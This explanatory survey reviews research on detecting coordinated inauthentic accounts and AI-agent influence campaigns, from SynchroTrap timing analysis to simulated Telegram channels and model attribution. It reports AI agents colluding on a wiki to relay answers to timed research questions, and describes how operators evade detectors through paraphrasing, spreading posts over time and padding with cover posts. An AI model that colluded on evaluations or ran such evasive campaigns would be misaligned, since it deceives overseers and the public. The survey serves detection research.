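The inspectors also judged only whether each account was malicious. Cao and colleagues call each cluster a campaign, but they didn't check whether one operator ran it. If two sellers worked for the same customer in the same week, their accounts could have ended up in one cluster. If one seller had two separate sets of customers, that seller's accounts could have been split between two clusters.

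As with CopyCatch, many of the accounts had real owners. Among the inspected accounts from app installations, 42.9% had been taken over by malware and 21.4% through social engineering, while 28.6% were fakes. These percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been very small. To account for the real owners, SynchroTrap cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster, which spared most of the owners' own actions.

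After the first month, SynchroTrap caught fewer accounts through Page likes and Instagram follows, and the number settled at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspect that operators had run out of accounts or had become less active to avoid detection. The figures would look the same if some operators had changed their timing.

### Why the actions should coincide

Cao and colleagues explain lockstep behaviour by the operator's economics, and the argument has three premises.

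First, machines and IP addresses cost money, and an operator often has them for a limited time. A hijacked computer may go offline or have its malware removed, and a rented one costs more the longer it runs. So the operator runs many accounts from the same machines during the same hours.

Second, accounts are expensive. The operator has to create or steal them and then maintain them, so it reuses them. If an account costs $2 and earns five cents per like, it must like 40 Pages to pay for itself. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) rely on the same incentive to reuse accounts in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, and point out that it disappears when accounts are practically free or the attack happens only once.

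Third, customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a certain date, so the accounts have to act on the same targets within the same few days.

The first two premises are about resources, and the third is about behaviour. Cao and colleagues conclude from all three that the accounts will act on the same targets, or from the same addresses, at about the same times.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Deadlines only explain why actions fall in the same days, since a customer who wants 5,000 followers by Friday doesn't care whether they arrive in the same hour. Closer timing has to come from shared machine time or from habit, because the easiest program to write runs through a list of accounts one after another. IP addresses may not have been very scarce either. The two million accounts used about 1.2 million of them, some belonging to cloud companies and some to shared access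 points where innocent people also connect.

AI agents mainly weaken the parts of the argument that depend on labour and habit. Each agent can follow its own schedule at little extra cost and do much of the work of keeping an account active. Addresses, phone numbers and payment cards still cost money, and AI companies have used such records to link accounts. The agents also still share a purpose, but they can pursue it without acting on the same object. If fifty agents praise a mattress in fifty different discussions, SynchroTrap has no common target to match.

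Cao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how many accounts can use one target or address undetected, however many the operator has. If the observation period contains w windows, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them. With their example values of one-hour windows over a week, w is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to be of practical use.

### Two accounts and ten targets

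Suppose two accounts each act once on the same ten targets, and on eight of the targets their actions are close enough in time to match. Each of the eight matched pairs counts as one action, and the other four actions are unmatched, which makes 12 distinct actions. The similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

Now suppose that each action falls at a random moment within the same six hours and the window is five minutes. To match, the second account's action has to land within five minutes before or after the first one's, and the chance of that is about 3% (ten minutes out of 360). Although both accounts did the same ten things for the same operator on the same afternoon, three times out of four none of the ten targets matches and the similarity is zero. With one match it is 1/19, or 0.05.

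A wider window would restore the matches, but it would also match innocent people. For example, two strangers who follow the same football club might react to the same ten posts, each at a random time within a day of the post. The table compares their similarity with that of the operator's two accounts, given an average number of matches.

| Window | Operator's accounts: chance of a match per target | Similarity | Two fans: chance of a match per post | Similarity |
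|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3% | 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.00 |
| 1 hour | 31% | 0.18 | 8% | 0.04 |
| 6 hours | 100% | 1.00 | 44% | 0.28 |

Across a large group, even a window that looks ideal for a single pair, such as six hours, can produce many accidental matches. If 50,000 of the club's fans react to all ten posts, there are 1.25 billion pairs to compare. When the detector links any two accounts with a similarity of at least one third (five matches out of ten), a five-minute window links about five pairs of fans by accident. A one-hour window links about 800,000 pairs, or 32 links per fan, and single-linkage clustering would put most of the fans in one cluster. Even if the detector required matches on all ten posts, a six-hour window would link the average fan to about 13 others.

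If an operator spread 200 accounts over six hours, as above, they would probably have no links under the five-minute window. Under the one-hour window, they would average 32 links each, the same as the fans.

The targets matter as much as the time window. Hardly anyone has a reason to like a dentist in Leeds, a poker app and a Brazilian singer in the same week, whereas thousands of people might like ten posts by the same club. Beutel and colleagues say CopyCatch rarely raises false alarms because most users like only a tiny fraction of all Pages. Lockstep detection should therefore work best against sellers with many unrelated customers, and worst against an operation that pushes one popular cause.

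In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested different time windows on 14 influence campaigns with known members. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within windows ranging from ten seconds to a day. Short windows found tightly synchronised groups. Long windows also found slower coordination, but they included people who had independently shared something popular. Letting consecutive windows overlap made little difference. Earlier studies had used windows from one second to several weeks, and Panayiotou and colleagues consider the choice an open problem.

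If an operator's accounts react as slowly and irregularly as the genuine audience, any time window that links them will link the audience too. This problem motivates *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulated Telegram built for testing detectors on AI-run campaigns. *TeleTwin* notes that most existing methods rely on copied material or tight timing, surface signals that language models make easy to avoid.

### Agents that coordinated without acting in step

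One recent incident provides logs from real agents. For about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of AI agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki to pass each other answers to timed research questions, while a volunteer moderator kept deleting their posts. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether the timing of the agents' edits revealed their coordination.

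The test takes all pairs of edits made to the same page within a set time of each other and counts how many pairs come from two different agents. It then shuffles the agents' names among the edits many times to see what chance would produce. In Murtuza's first attempt, the program removed every pair made by a single agent before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were certain to come from different agents. This made the result look highly significant (p ≈ 0.0005).

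The corrected test was also significant, but in the opposite direction. Edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than expected by chance. Yet the agents had plainly been coordinating. Murtuza found terms used in passing on messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and question-round numbers, in 4,320 edits (31.6% of the total).

The likely explanation is that an agent often edits a page several times in a row, while the agent that needs the message may arrive hours later. A timing test can therefore miss coordination even when, as here, the agents make no effort to hide it.

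The test looked for coordination and not for a common operator, and the fact that the agents named the same supplier doesn't establish one.

### Google's SAFE: adding other evidence

If timing is too weak on its own, a platform can combine it with other traces. In *The Synthetic Gap* (2026), Mathur, Zhao and colleagues describe SAFE, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner, which Google engineers built to investigate groups of video channels that mass-produce AI-generated material. They write that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps", meaning they miss part of an operation. Each channel publishes its own variation, often adapted to a particular place, so the videos differ too much for Google's grouping of repetitive videos to link them. The people behind the channels still behave in similar ways.

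SAFE is itself a team of AI agents. It starts with a suspicious cluster of channels, which a root agent passes to three others. One examines how the channels are related. Another examines infrastructure and behaviour, including network providers, device fingerprints, upload times and bursts of publishing. The third examines the content, using one language model trained on known violations of Google's rules and another that assesses from a few examples whether a video breaks the spirit of the rules. The root agent checks their findings and decides whether the cluster is a coordinated attack or ordinary activity.

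Combining the evidence should reduce false merges. Students on a university network share addresses but don't all publish the same kind of synthetic video. Hobbyists who use the same video generator produce similar videos but upload them from different devices at different times.

SAFE does less for false splits because it begins with a cluster that another method has already found. A channel that was never linked to the others doesn't reach the content agent as part of their group. The paper's sample finding also relies on familiar signals, since all the channels run the same version of an operating system and upload within the same five seconds. SynchroTrap would probably have caught them too if they had shared an address. Google reports that SAFE makes investigations faster, but that doesn't mean it finds more of each operation.

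*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Mathur, Liu and colleagues) describes a companion system that removes such clusters on a large scale. It first groups accounts by infrastructure and behaviour, then checks whether enough of a group's channels publish similar synthetic content. For stories read by artificial voices, 95% of the violations it flagged automatically were real, and it caught 83% of all violations. An abstract on Google Research's *Abhinav Mathur* page gives a false positive rate below 0.05% in a test with 16,250 candidate channels a week, which means at most about eight innocent channels were wrongly flagged each week.

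These figures measure whether the system recognises spam. The clusters contain accounts likely to belong to "the same actor or automated generation script", and the system does not need to determine which. The distinction makes little difference when removing spam, since the channels break the rules either way, but it matters a great deal when looking for an operator, as it did with the marketing software on Renren.

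## AI-written campaigns planted on Telegram: a test with known members

SynchroTrap found about two million accounts in a month, but nobody knows how many it missed. To measure that, researchers need accounts whose operator they already know. The usual substitute is a takedown list of accounts that a platform has removed and attributed to one operation.

*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote et al., 2024) provides such lists for 26 campaigns that a platform had attributed to 16 state actors. It also includes 303,000 comparison accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days. These accounts count as innocent only because they weren't on the lists. Seckin and colleagues point out that if a state operation used the hashtag #crypto, the comparison accounts may include a spammer's network promoting a cryptocurrency. A detector that correctly finds this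 network would be scored as raising false alarms.

A takedown list contains only what the platform's own methods could catch, so a high score on it partly measures agreement with those methods. The operations that imitate ordinary users best are probably missing from it. Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. According to *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data* (2023), they can make qualified guesses from suspicious similarities, but they can't know whether two users coordinated or just behaved alike.

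Mannocci and colleagues describe two alternatives. Researchers can inspect the clusters a detector returns for familiar signs of coordination, but this gives no objective score. Or they can create the coordinated accounts themselves, so that they know every member, although the campaign is only as realistic as they can make it.

### Similarity networks before language models

Most detectors in such tests build similarity networks, which link accounts that left similar traces. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method. The analyst first conjectures what independent users would be unlikely to do, then picks a trace that would reveal it.

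Almost anything can serve as the trace. In one of the paper's five case studies, it was the account name, which Twitter users could change and reuse. Six accounts passed seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, among themselves and seemed to be collecting money from both sides. Comparing their opinions would have put some of them in opposing groups.

In another case, the trace was the sequence of hashtags an account used in a day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The app posted on behalf of its users, so the trace led to shared software and probably not to a single operator. Pacheco and colleagues say their method finds coordination but doesn't reveal its intent or authenticity. They also foresaw that an operator might paraphrase messages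 with a language model (GPT-2 at the time), but expected the hashtags to expose the accounts.

These networks performed poorly even on older operations. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested five traces on Twitter takedowns from six countries, with data up to 2020. At the thresholds used in earlier studies, the average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.47 for similar text to 0.61 for shared links. Tuning the thresholds raised these two figures to 0.52 and 0.72. The best unsupervised method, which combined all five traces and ranked accounts by their centrality in the resulting network, reached 0.84.

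### Building a campaign

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted AI-written campaigns in data from Telegram. Telegram users often follow channels, which are one-way feeds that can forward each other's posts. The platform moderates little and publishes no takedown lists. The data contain 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, posted between March and August 2025, a period that included fighting in Gaza and a war between Israel and Iran. The researchers added the planted channels only to their own files, not to Telegram.

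Each campaign has 5, 10 or 20 channels, and each channel imitates the style of a real one. A language model receives the real channel's title, description and some of its posts, then writes ten ordinary posts a day about that day's headlines. These provide cover for the campaign posts, which the channel usually publishes four times a day, but only once a day in the least active campaigns. The campaign stories are all fictional. Some are about invented organisations, such as a relief group that diverts aid convoys, and others are vague rumours, for example that a new humanitarian corridor will open.

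The campaigns use four writing styles. In the copied style, all channels post the same text. In the paraphrased style, each posts its own rewording. The two-language style also uses rewordings, but half the channels write in Russian and half in English. In the persona style, each channel restates the claim in its borrowed voice.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also varied the timing, with posts either within five minutes of each other or spread over six hours, and gave some campaigns a shared link. Most campaigns ran in two calm weeks of July, and a few ran in the first two weeks of the Israel-Iran war, when real channels posted most. They generated each of the 20 combinations three times and averaged the results.

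Five detectors then compared every pair of channels:

- **Identical text** counts posts with the same wording within an hour.
- **Shared links** counts posts with the same web address within an hour.
- **Synchrony** checks whether two channels post in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict.
- **Word overlap** counts posts with nearly the same words and word pairs within six hours.
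- **Meaning similarity** turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and counts posts within six hours whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The embedding model places a Russian sentence close to its English translation.

### Why the detectors divide by volume

The link between two channels has the weight c/√(n₁n₂), where c is the number of matching pairs of posts between them, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts they published. A channel's score is the sum of the weights of its five strongest links.

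Without the division, big news channels dominated the ranking in the researchers' first tests, because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts. The table shows the effect for three invented pairs, assuming that each campaign post matches only its counterpart in the other channel.

| Pair of channels | Posts per channel per day | Matches per day | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large news channels | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
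| Campaign, four campaign posts a day | 14 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Campaign, one campaign post a day | 11 | 1 | 0.09 |

The news channels look five times as suspicious as the louder campaign by raw count. After the division, the louder campaign has almost three times the weight of the news channels, because its channels share a much larger part of what they publish. The quieter campaign still has slightly less weight than the news channels.

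### What each detector caught

The table gives the ROC-AUC for selected campaigns. Unless noted otherwise, they have ten channels, four campaign posts a day and no shared link.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Word overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
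| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The same, with five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Two languages, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Vague rumour, paraphrased, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
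| Vague rumour, persona style, over six hours, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The detectors for identical text, shared links and synchrony each catch one habit perfectly or almost perfectly, but are close to guessing once the operator drops it. Rewording messages with a language model is easy, and so is waiting a few hours. Dropping the link is harder if the operator needs visitors. A campaign that sells something has to send people somewhere, although it could give each channel its own web address.

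Operators can remove these traces, but some may not. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT. Programs for recognising AI-written text couldn't tell them from human accounts, but the accounts replied to and reposted each other so much that their coordination was visible. In 2026, *Israel-Hamas War on X* still found campaigns that relied on copied text and concentrated reposting.

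Word overlap holds up better, but it loses accuracy with few channels, with vague rumours that contain no unusual names, and during the war, when it scored 0.81 on a paraphrased campaign. Some of its success may come from two flaws in the planted channels that a more careful operator would avoid. Cutting the campaign posts from four a day to one barely changed its score on the paraphrased rumour (0.74 and 0.75), so some of the overlap may have come from the cover posts, which one model had written from the same headlines. In the persona campaigns, 3% to 6% of the campaign posts were also exact copies, because the model had failed to rewrite them.

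Meaning similarity found every campaign with four posts a day, whatever its style, language, timing or size. Similar text scored only 0.47 in the Twitter test by Luceri and colleagues, which also used multilingual embeddings. The two tests differ in several ways. On Twitter, one pair of similar posts within a year was enough to link two accounts, and the link's weight didn't depend on how much they posted. The planted channels also repeated one story together four times a day, while the members of a real operation may each have a different job.

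The fictional stories probably made detection easier too. An invented relief group appears nowhere in the real data, so only campaign channels could match each other on it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis argue that the fiction doesn't weaken the test, because the detectors measure how channels coordinate, not whether a claim is true. But real operations often push claims that many independent people also make, such as that a government is losing a war. The vague rumours in the test are closer to such claims, but even with these, no real channel could have picked up the story from the campaign.

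### One campaign post a day

For the two campaigns with one post a day, ROC-AUC remained at 0.94 and 0.87, but average precision fell to 0.32 and 0.18. On average, one of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the paraphrased campaign, and fewer than one belonged to the persona campaign.

Both scores can be right because there were only ten campaign channels among up to 195 real ones. If 12 real channels rank first, then all ten campaign channels, then the remaining 183 real ones, the ROC-AUC is 0.94 but the average precision is only 0.29. With 25 real channels at the top, the scores are 0.87 and 0.17. These simple rankings come close to both measured results.

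Which score matters more depends on how many channels an investigator can check. Checking ten would turn up almost nothing, while checking 35 would turn up the whole campaign in either of these rankings. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common view that precision-based scores are generally better when members are rare, in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*.

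On a platform of 100,000 accounts, however, an ROC-AUC of 0.94 would mean that about 6,000 innocent accounts rank as more suspicious than a typical campaign member. Tests rarely include so many innocent accounts for each coordinated one. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) observes that coordinated accounts are usually a tiny share of the total, whereas several earlier studies of political conversations had between two and 25 authentic accounts for each inauthentic one. The Telegram test is in the same range, with about 20 real channels for each planted one.

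The link weight explains why quiet campaigns are hard to find. In a week of real data with no campaign, the median score among the channels the researchers later simulated was 0.14, and one channel in ten scored above 0.44. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, a campaign channel with four campaign posts a day would score 1.43 (five links of about 0.29), far above nearly all the real channels. With one campaign post a day it would score 0.45, and about one real channel in ten scores that high without any campaign.

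The link weight depends on the share of a channel's posts that belong to the campaign, so an operator can lower it by adding cover posts, without cutting campaign posts. A channel with four campaign posts and 40 cover posts a day has the same link weights as a channel with one campaign post and ten cover posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't test this against the real channels, but the arithmetic suggests that an operator could hide a high-volume campaign by paying for more AI-written cover posts. Subscribers might tire of so many posts, though.

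### Which real channels the detectors flagged

To compare false alarms, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels. With four campaign posts a day, the meaning-similarity detector flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels. For the persona campaign with one post a day, it flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or roughly 32, while catching eight campaign channels.

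These errors fell unevenly across the types of channel. Meaning similarity flagged 30% of the channels labelled "alternative geopolitics", 29% of those that collect reports from public sources, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. In the war weeks, word overlap instead flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The exact rates in such small groups mean little.

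The likely cause is that some kinds of channel repeat the same sources. Two channels that relay every report from the same news agency publish posts with the same meaning within hours of each other. Neither detector uses political views, but relaying the same source is more common in some political communities than in others. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns would therefore suspend more channels from those communities.

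Some of these false alarms may be correct detections, because the researchers can only assume that the 195 real channels don't belong to a campaign. Fourteen of those channels belong to Russian state outlets and officials, and some of them may well follow common instructions. The test solves the problem of missing members, since the researchers know which channels they planted, but like takedown data it can't confirm that the other accounts are innocent.

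### When AI agents also write the background

In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real channels with 100 AI agents. Each agent imitated one channel, using its description, sample posts, usual hours and favourite sources. Every simulated hour, active agents read up to 12 recent messages and decided what to write or forward. Another 20 channels, mostly state media and official bodies, replayed their real messages, which brought news into the simulation. Nobody told the agents about the coming war, but in June their daily number of posts about the conflict rose and fell with the number on the real channels (correlation 0.93).

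The researchers then added campaign channels, which posted four times a day as before. No detector worked. Meaning similarity had a ROC-AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, including on the kind of paraphrased campaign it had detected perfectly among real channels. Word overlap did about as well on that campaign, and the other three detectors did no better than guessing. Meaning similarity had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels to catch 80% of the campaign channels.

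The main reason is that the agents' posts were so alike. Without any campaign, the median score for meaning similarity was 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times the median of 0.14 for the corresponding real channels. If two channels post equally often, the weight of their link is the average number of matches per post. A score of 6.1 therefore corresponds to about 1.2 matches per post with each of a channel's five closest neighbours, while the real median corresponds to one match in about 36 posts. The detector looks for channels that keep expressing the same ideas within a few hours of each other, and nearly all the agents did.

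Campaign channels also published 45.5 cover posts a day in this experiment, instead of ten. By the earlier calculation, this alone would reduce their score from 1.43 to about 0.40, so they might have been hard to find even among real channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that the experiment mixes the two causes but consider the similar background much more important. The medians support this view, since 0.40 is far below 6.1. Still, a more varied background would probably not have restored the perfect scores.

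The agents were alike for at least two reasons. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote for all of them, and they read much the same news. The owners of real channels had the same news, but they also read other things, talked to people and had long-standing interests. The agents had no memory beyond their sample posts and the last six hours of messages. They wrote about the conflict in 55% of their posts in June, compared with 38% for the real channels, and tended to forward the same items.

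Other research supports the general finding but not any particular number. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that simulated conversations were more uniform in meaning than human group chats, and that roles written by people reduced this uniformity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models all produce similar answers. It attributed much of the measured similarity to the models answering the same prompt, and found that different prompting reliably increased variety. The factor of 40 could therefore be much smaller for agents that have richer memories and read different material.

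It would probably also change if the agents used several models, but a detector might then group agents by model supplier and mistake each group for a campaign. In simulated networks with a mix of models, *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) identified an agent's model from its wording 92% of the time, but its persona only 33% of the time.

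### Agents that believed the campaign

To simulate a successful campaign, the researchers made each campaign channel a regular source for five ordinary agents in some runs. The agents rarely forwarded campaign posts, but they began to repeat the stories in their own words. In each of the two runs with a paraphrased campaign, 15 agents did this, publishing 46 such posts in one run and 31 in the other. Most of these agents were regular readers of a campaign channel. When no ordinary agent read the campaign channels, none repeated the stories.

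An agent that has picked up a story publishes the same claim as the campaign, at about the same time and in different words. Meaning similarity can't distinguish this agent from a campaign member, because it measures what channels publish, not why they publish it. In each paraphrased run, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 agents that had repeated the stories. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that persuaded channels are among those most likely to look like members.

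The numbers give this only modest support, because the detector also flagged about half of the agents that hadn't repeated anything. With 15 agents per run, the difference between 73% and 51% could easily be chance. The argument is still plausible, and the effect might be clearer on a real platform, where an ordinary channel has few matches and a borrowed story would stand out. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using other evidence to separate persuaded channels from members, such as an account's history and which channel influenced which.

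### BotSim: AI accounts among real Reddit users

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier added 1,000 AI accounts to data on 1,907 real users from six news forums on Reddit. They created the AI accounts with GPT-4o-mini and gave them the task of spreading disinformation. They then tested 11 detectors. One that used only text was right 50.8% of the time, less than the 66% it would have scored by answering "human" every time. The best detector, a graph neural network that also used the pattern of replies, was right 89.9% of the time.

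That result is less encouraging than it looks, because Qiao and colleagues had collected the human posts beforehand, so AI accounts could reply to people but people never replied to them. They recognised that this gave the graph methods an artificial clue. When they reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, accuracy at first declined. They expect graph methods to become less reliable as people interact more with convincing AI accounts. The Renren fakes had many genuine friends, which suggests that their expectation is realistic.

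Detectors also have an easier task in BotSim than in the Telegram test, because they only have to decide whether an account is human. One operator ran all 1,000 AI accounts, but the detectors would have scored the same if each account had had a different operator. The Telegram test does look for accounts that act together, but it plants one campaign at a time and scores each channel instead of assigning it to a group. So neither test measures how often a detector would mistake two operators for one because they push the same story, or because their agents run on the same model and write alike.

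## Linking accounts by what they write

Agents can write alike because they run on the same model, because someone gave them similar personas and instructions, or because they share an operator whose knowledge and goals affect what they write. Suppose two accounts recommend the same accountant in Porto. If both call her advice "a breath of fresh air", their model may produce that phrase often. If both open with a joke about tax forms, someone may have instructed them to. If both mention that she is moving offices in March, which nobody has announced, the information probably came from one person.

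An operator supplies only an agent's instructions and private knowledge. The model, which shapes nearly every sentence the agent writes, comes from a supplier with many other customers.

### How people give themselves away

Authorship attribution, or identifying a writer from a text, traditionally relies on writing habits that have little to do with the topic. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) lists the usual ones: function word frequencies, sentence structure and character n-grams. Function words, such as "of", "but" and "which", are needed on any topic. Character n-grams are runs of n consecutive characters. With n = 3, "colour" contains col, olo, lou and our, while "color" contains col, olo and lor, so the counts reflect spelling as well as word endings. An analyst counts many such features in each text and checks whether the counts are similar.

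Researchers in this tradition treat a shared topic as a nuisance, because two strangers who write about sailing will both use sailing words. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) instead links accounts mainly by what people say.

Their method has four steps. A language model reads an account's posts and summarizes details that could identify the author, such as a job, a city, interests and facts mentioned in passing. A search program then converts these summaries into embeddings and finds the candidates whose embeddings are most similar. Next, a language model reasons about the shortlist and picks the best match or none. Finally, each match gets a confidence score so the researchers can discard doubtful ones.

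Lermen and colleagues report recall at a fixed precision, which is the share of true matches the method finds when, say, 99% of the links it proposes are right. In one test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the correct matches because these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links before the test. The method found 45.1% of the people at 99% precision and 54.2% at 90%. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

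Two other tests split each Reddit user's activity in two and measured how often the method could rejoin the halves. With a one-year gap between the halves, it rejoined about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision. When it could use only people's opinions of films, posted in different forums, it rejoined 2.8%. At 90% precision, it rejoined 3.1% of users who had discussed just one film in both halves, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

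In all these figures, every user has a true match among the candidates, whereas most accounts on a platform have none. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, simpler versions of their method would still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision. At that precision, the method could propose a false match for at most about one unmatched user in a million. The estimate is shaky because the test had only 5,000 unmatched users. There must have been no false matches among them, since a single one would have cut the precision to about 4%, but zero errors in 5,000 can't establish a rate of one in a million.

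The method also relies on clues such as jobs, schools, home towns, hobbies and favourite films, which in a generated persona describe the invented character, not the operator. An operator in Leeds can present one agent as a retired nurse in Ohio and another as a student in Manila, and the method would correctly separate the two characters but miss their shared operator. It could also wrongly merge the accounts of two operators who each asked for a retired nurse in Ohio. Facts the operator supplied by accident might still work as clues.

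Adding measurements of style would help less with agents than it does with people. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a method in which a language model judges whether two texts have the same author, using a list of measured features such as the proportion of words that appear only once in a text. With agents, many of these features would come from the model that wrote the text.

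### The botnet that posted its own refusals

Yang and Menczer found their 1,140 ChatGPT-driven Twitter accounts because an operator carelessly let some of them tweet ChatGPT's refusals. In these refusals, ChatGPT typically described itself as an AI language model. A search for "as an ai language model", covering October 2022 to April 2023, returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

In a sample of 100 of these accounts, about 76 seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT rather than to a botnet. Among the others, Yang and Menczer noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which gave the "fox8" botnet its name. They then collected every account that linked to any of the three. The sites' domains were registered within two days of each other, and the sites shared an IP address. The links were therefore evidence of a common operator, while the telltale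 phrase only indicated which model was used.

The refusals also exposed some of the operator's instructions. Of 1,205 self-revealing tweets, 81% were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, and 12% were statements that the model couldn't do something, such as browse Twitter. Operators can easily prevent this kind of leak, and Yang and Menczer expected later operators to filter out such phrases or use models that don't refuse.

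Existing detectors did badly. Botometer, which used more than 1,000 features of an account to recognise bots, missed almost all of them. GPTZero, a program for recognising AI-written text, gave even the refusals a near-zero chance of being AI-written. OpenAI's own text classifier rated the refusals as likely to be AI-written, but its scores for the bots' other tweets varied widely.

Averaging the OpenAI scores for each account looked more promising in a test set that was half bots. But when Yang and Menczer tried this on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few seemed suspicious. Some of the 250 had posted one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored above the threshold. These tools are old, and like the detectors in the BotSim test, they weren't designed to show which accounts belonged together.

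*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) analyzes the same accounts without using their wording. It turns each account's history into one string of symbols for actions (post, reply, repost) and another for kinds of content (text, link, hashtag, image), then measures how much each stretch of a string differs from what came before. The fox8 accounts varied their actions about as much as people do, but varied their kinds of content more. Accounts in the same state-run campaign showed similar patterns of change, and these patterns differed between campaigns. That comes closer to identifying an operator, although an operator who knew about the method could give each agent its own posting habits.

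### Different models, similar ideas

Two agents may express the same unusual idea without anyone having told them to, because different language models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, sampled 50 answers per request from each model, and compared the answers using embeddings. For the 25 models they discuss in most detail, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

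Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of this similarity to the shared prompt. They found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the prompt does not explain all of the similarity between models. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined an earlier example by asking 15 models for a metaphor about time and collecting 750 answers. About 80% compared time to a river, and 16% compared it to a pickpocket, sometimes in a list with other metaphors. An investigator might reasonably suspect copying if two human writers both called time a pickpocket, but the same match between two AI agents is weak evidence, because about one in six of the models' answers contained it.

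When agents on a platform reply to the same post or read the same news, their prompts have much in common, though they usually aren't identical. The simulated Telegram channels, for example, read the same news.

### Recognising the model

Models that converge on the same ideas can still word them differently. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the current consensus is that there is no single AI style and that the default voices of models such as ChatGPT and Gemini are as distinct as those of individual people. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on different models' answers to the same prompts, and it identified which model had written a text with high accuracy. But it did only slightly better than chance at distinguishing texts from one model run with different sampling settings, which control how random the model's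 word choices are.

These classifiers become less reliable when conditions change. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts a separate copy of a language model to the writing of each of five model families, such as GPT and Claude. It then checks, word by word, which copy would have been most likely to produce a new text, and limits how much any single word can count so that one odd word can't decide the result. The texts are short, about 90 to 220 words, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

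| What differs from the training texts | Correct family |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% |
| Subject area, and the model now has a persona | 98.0% |
| Version of the model | 84.3% |
| All of these | 74.3% |

Giving an agent a persona therefore does little to hide its model family. Moving to a new version of the model hides it better, and suppliers release new versions often, so a platform would have to keep retraining its classifier.

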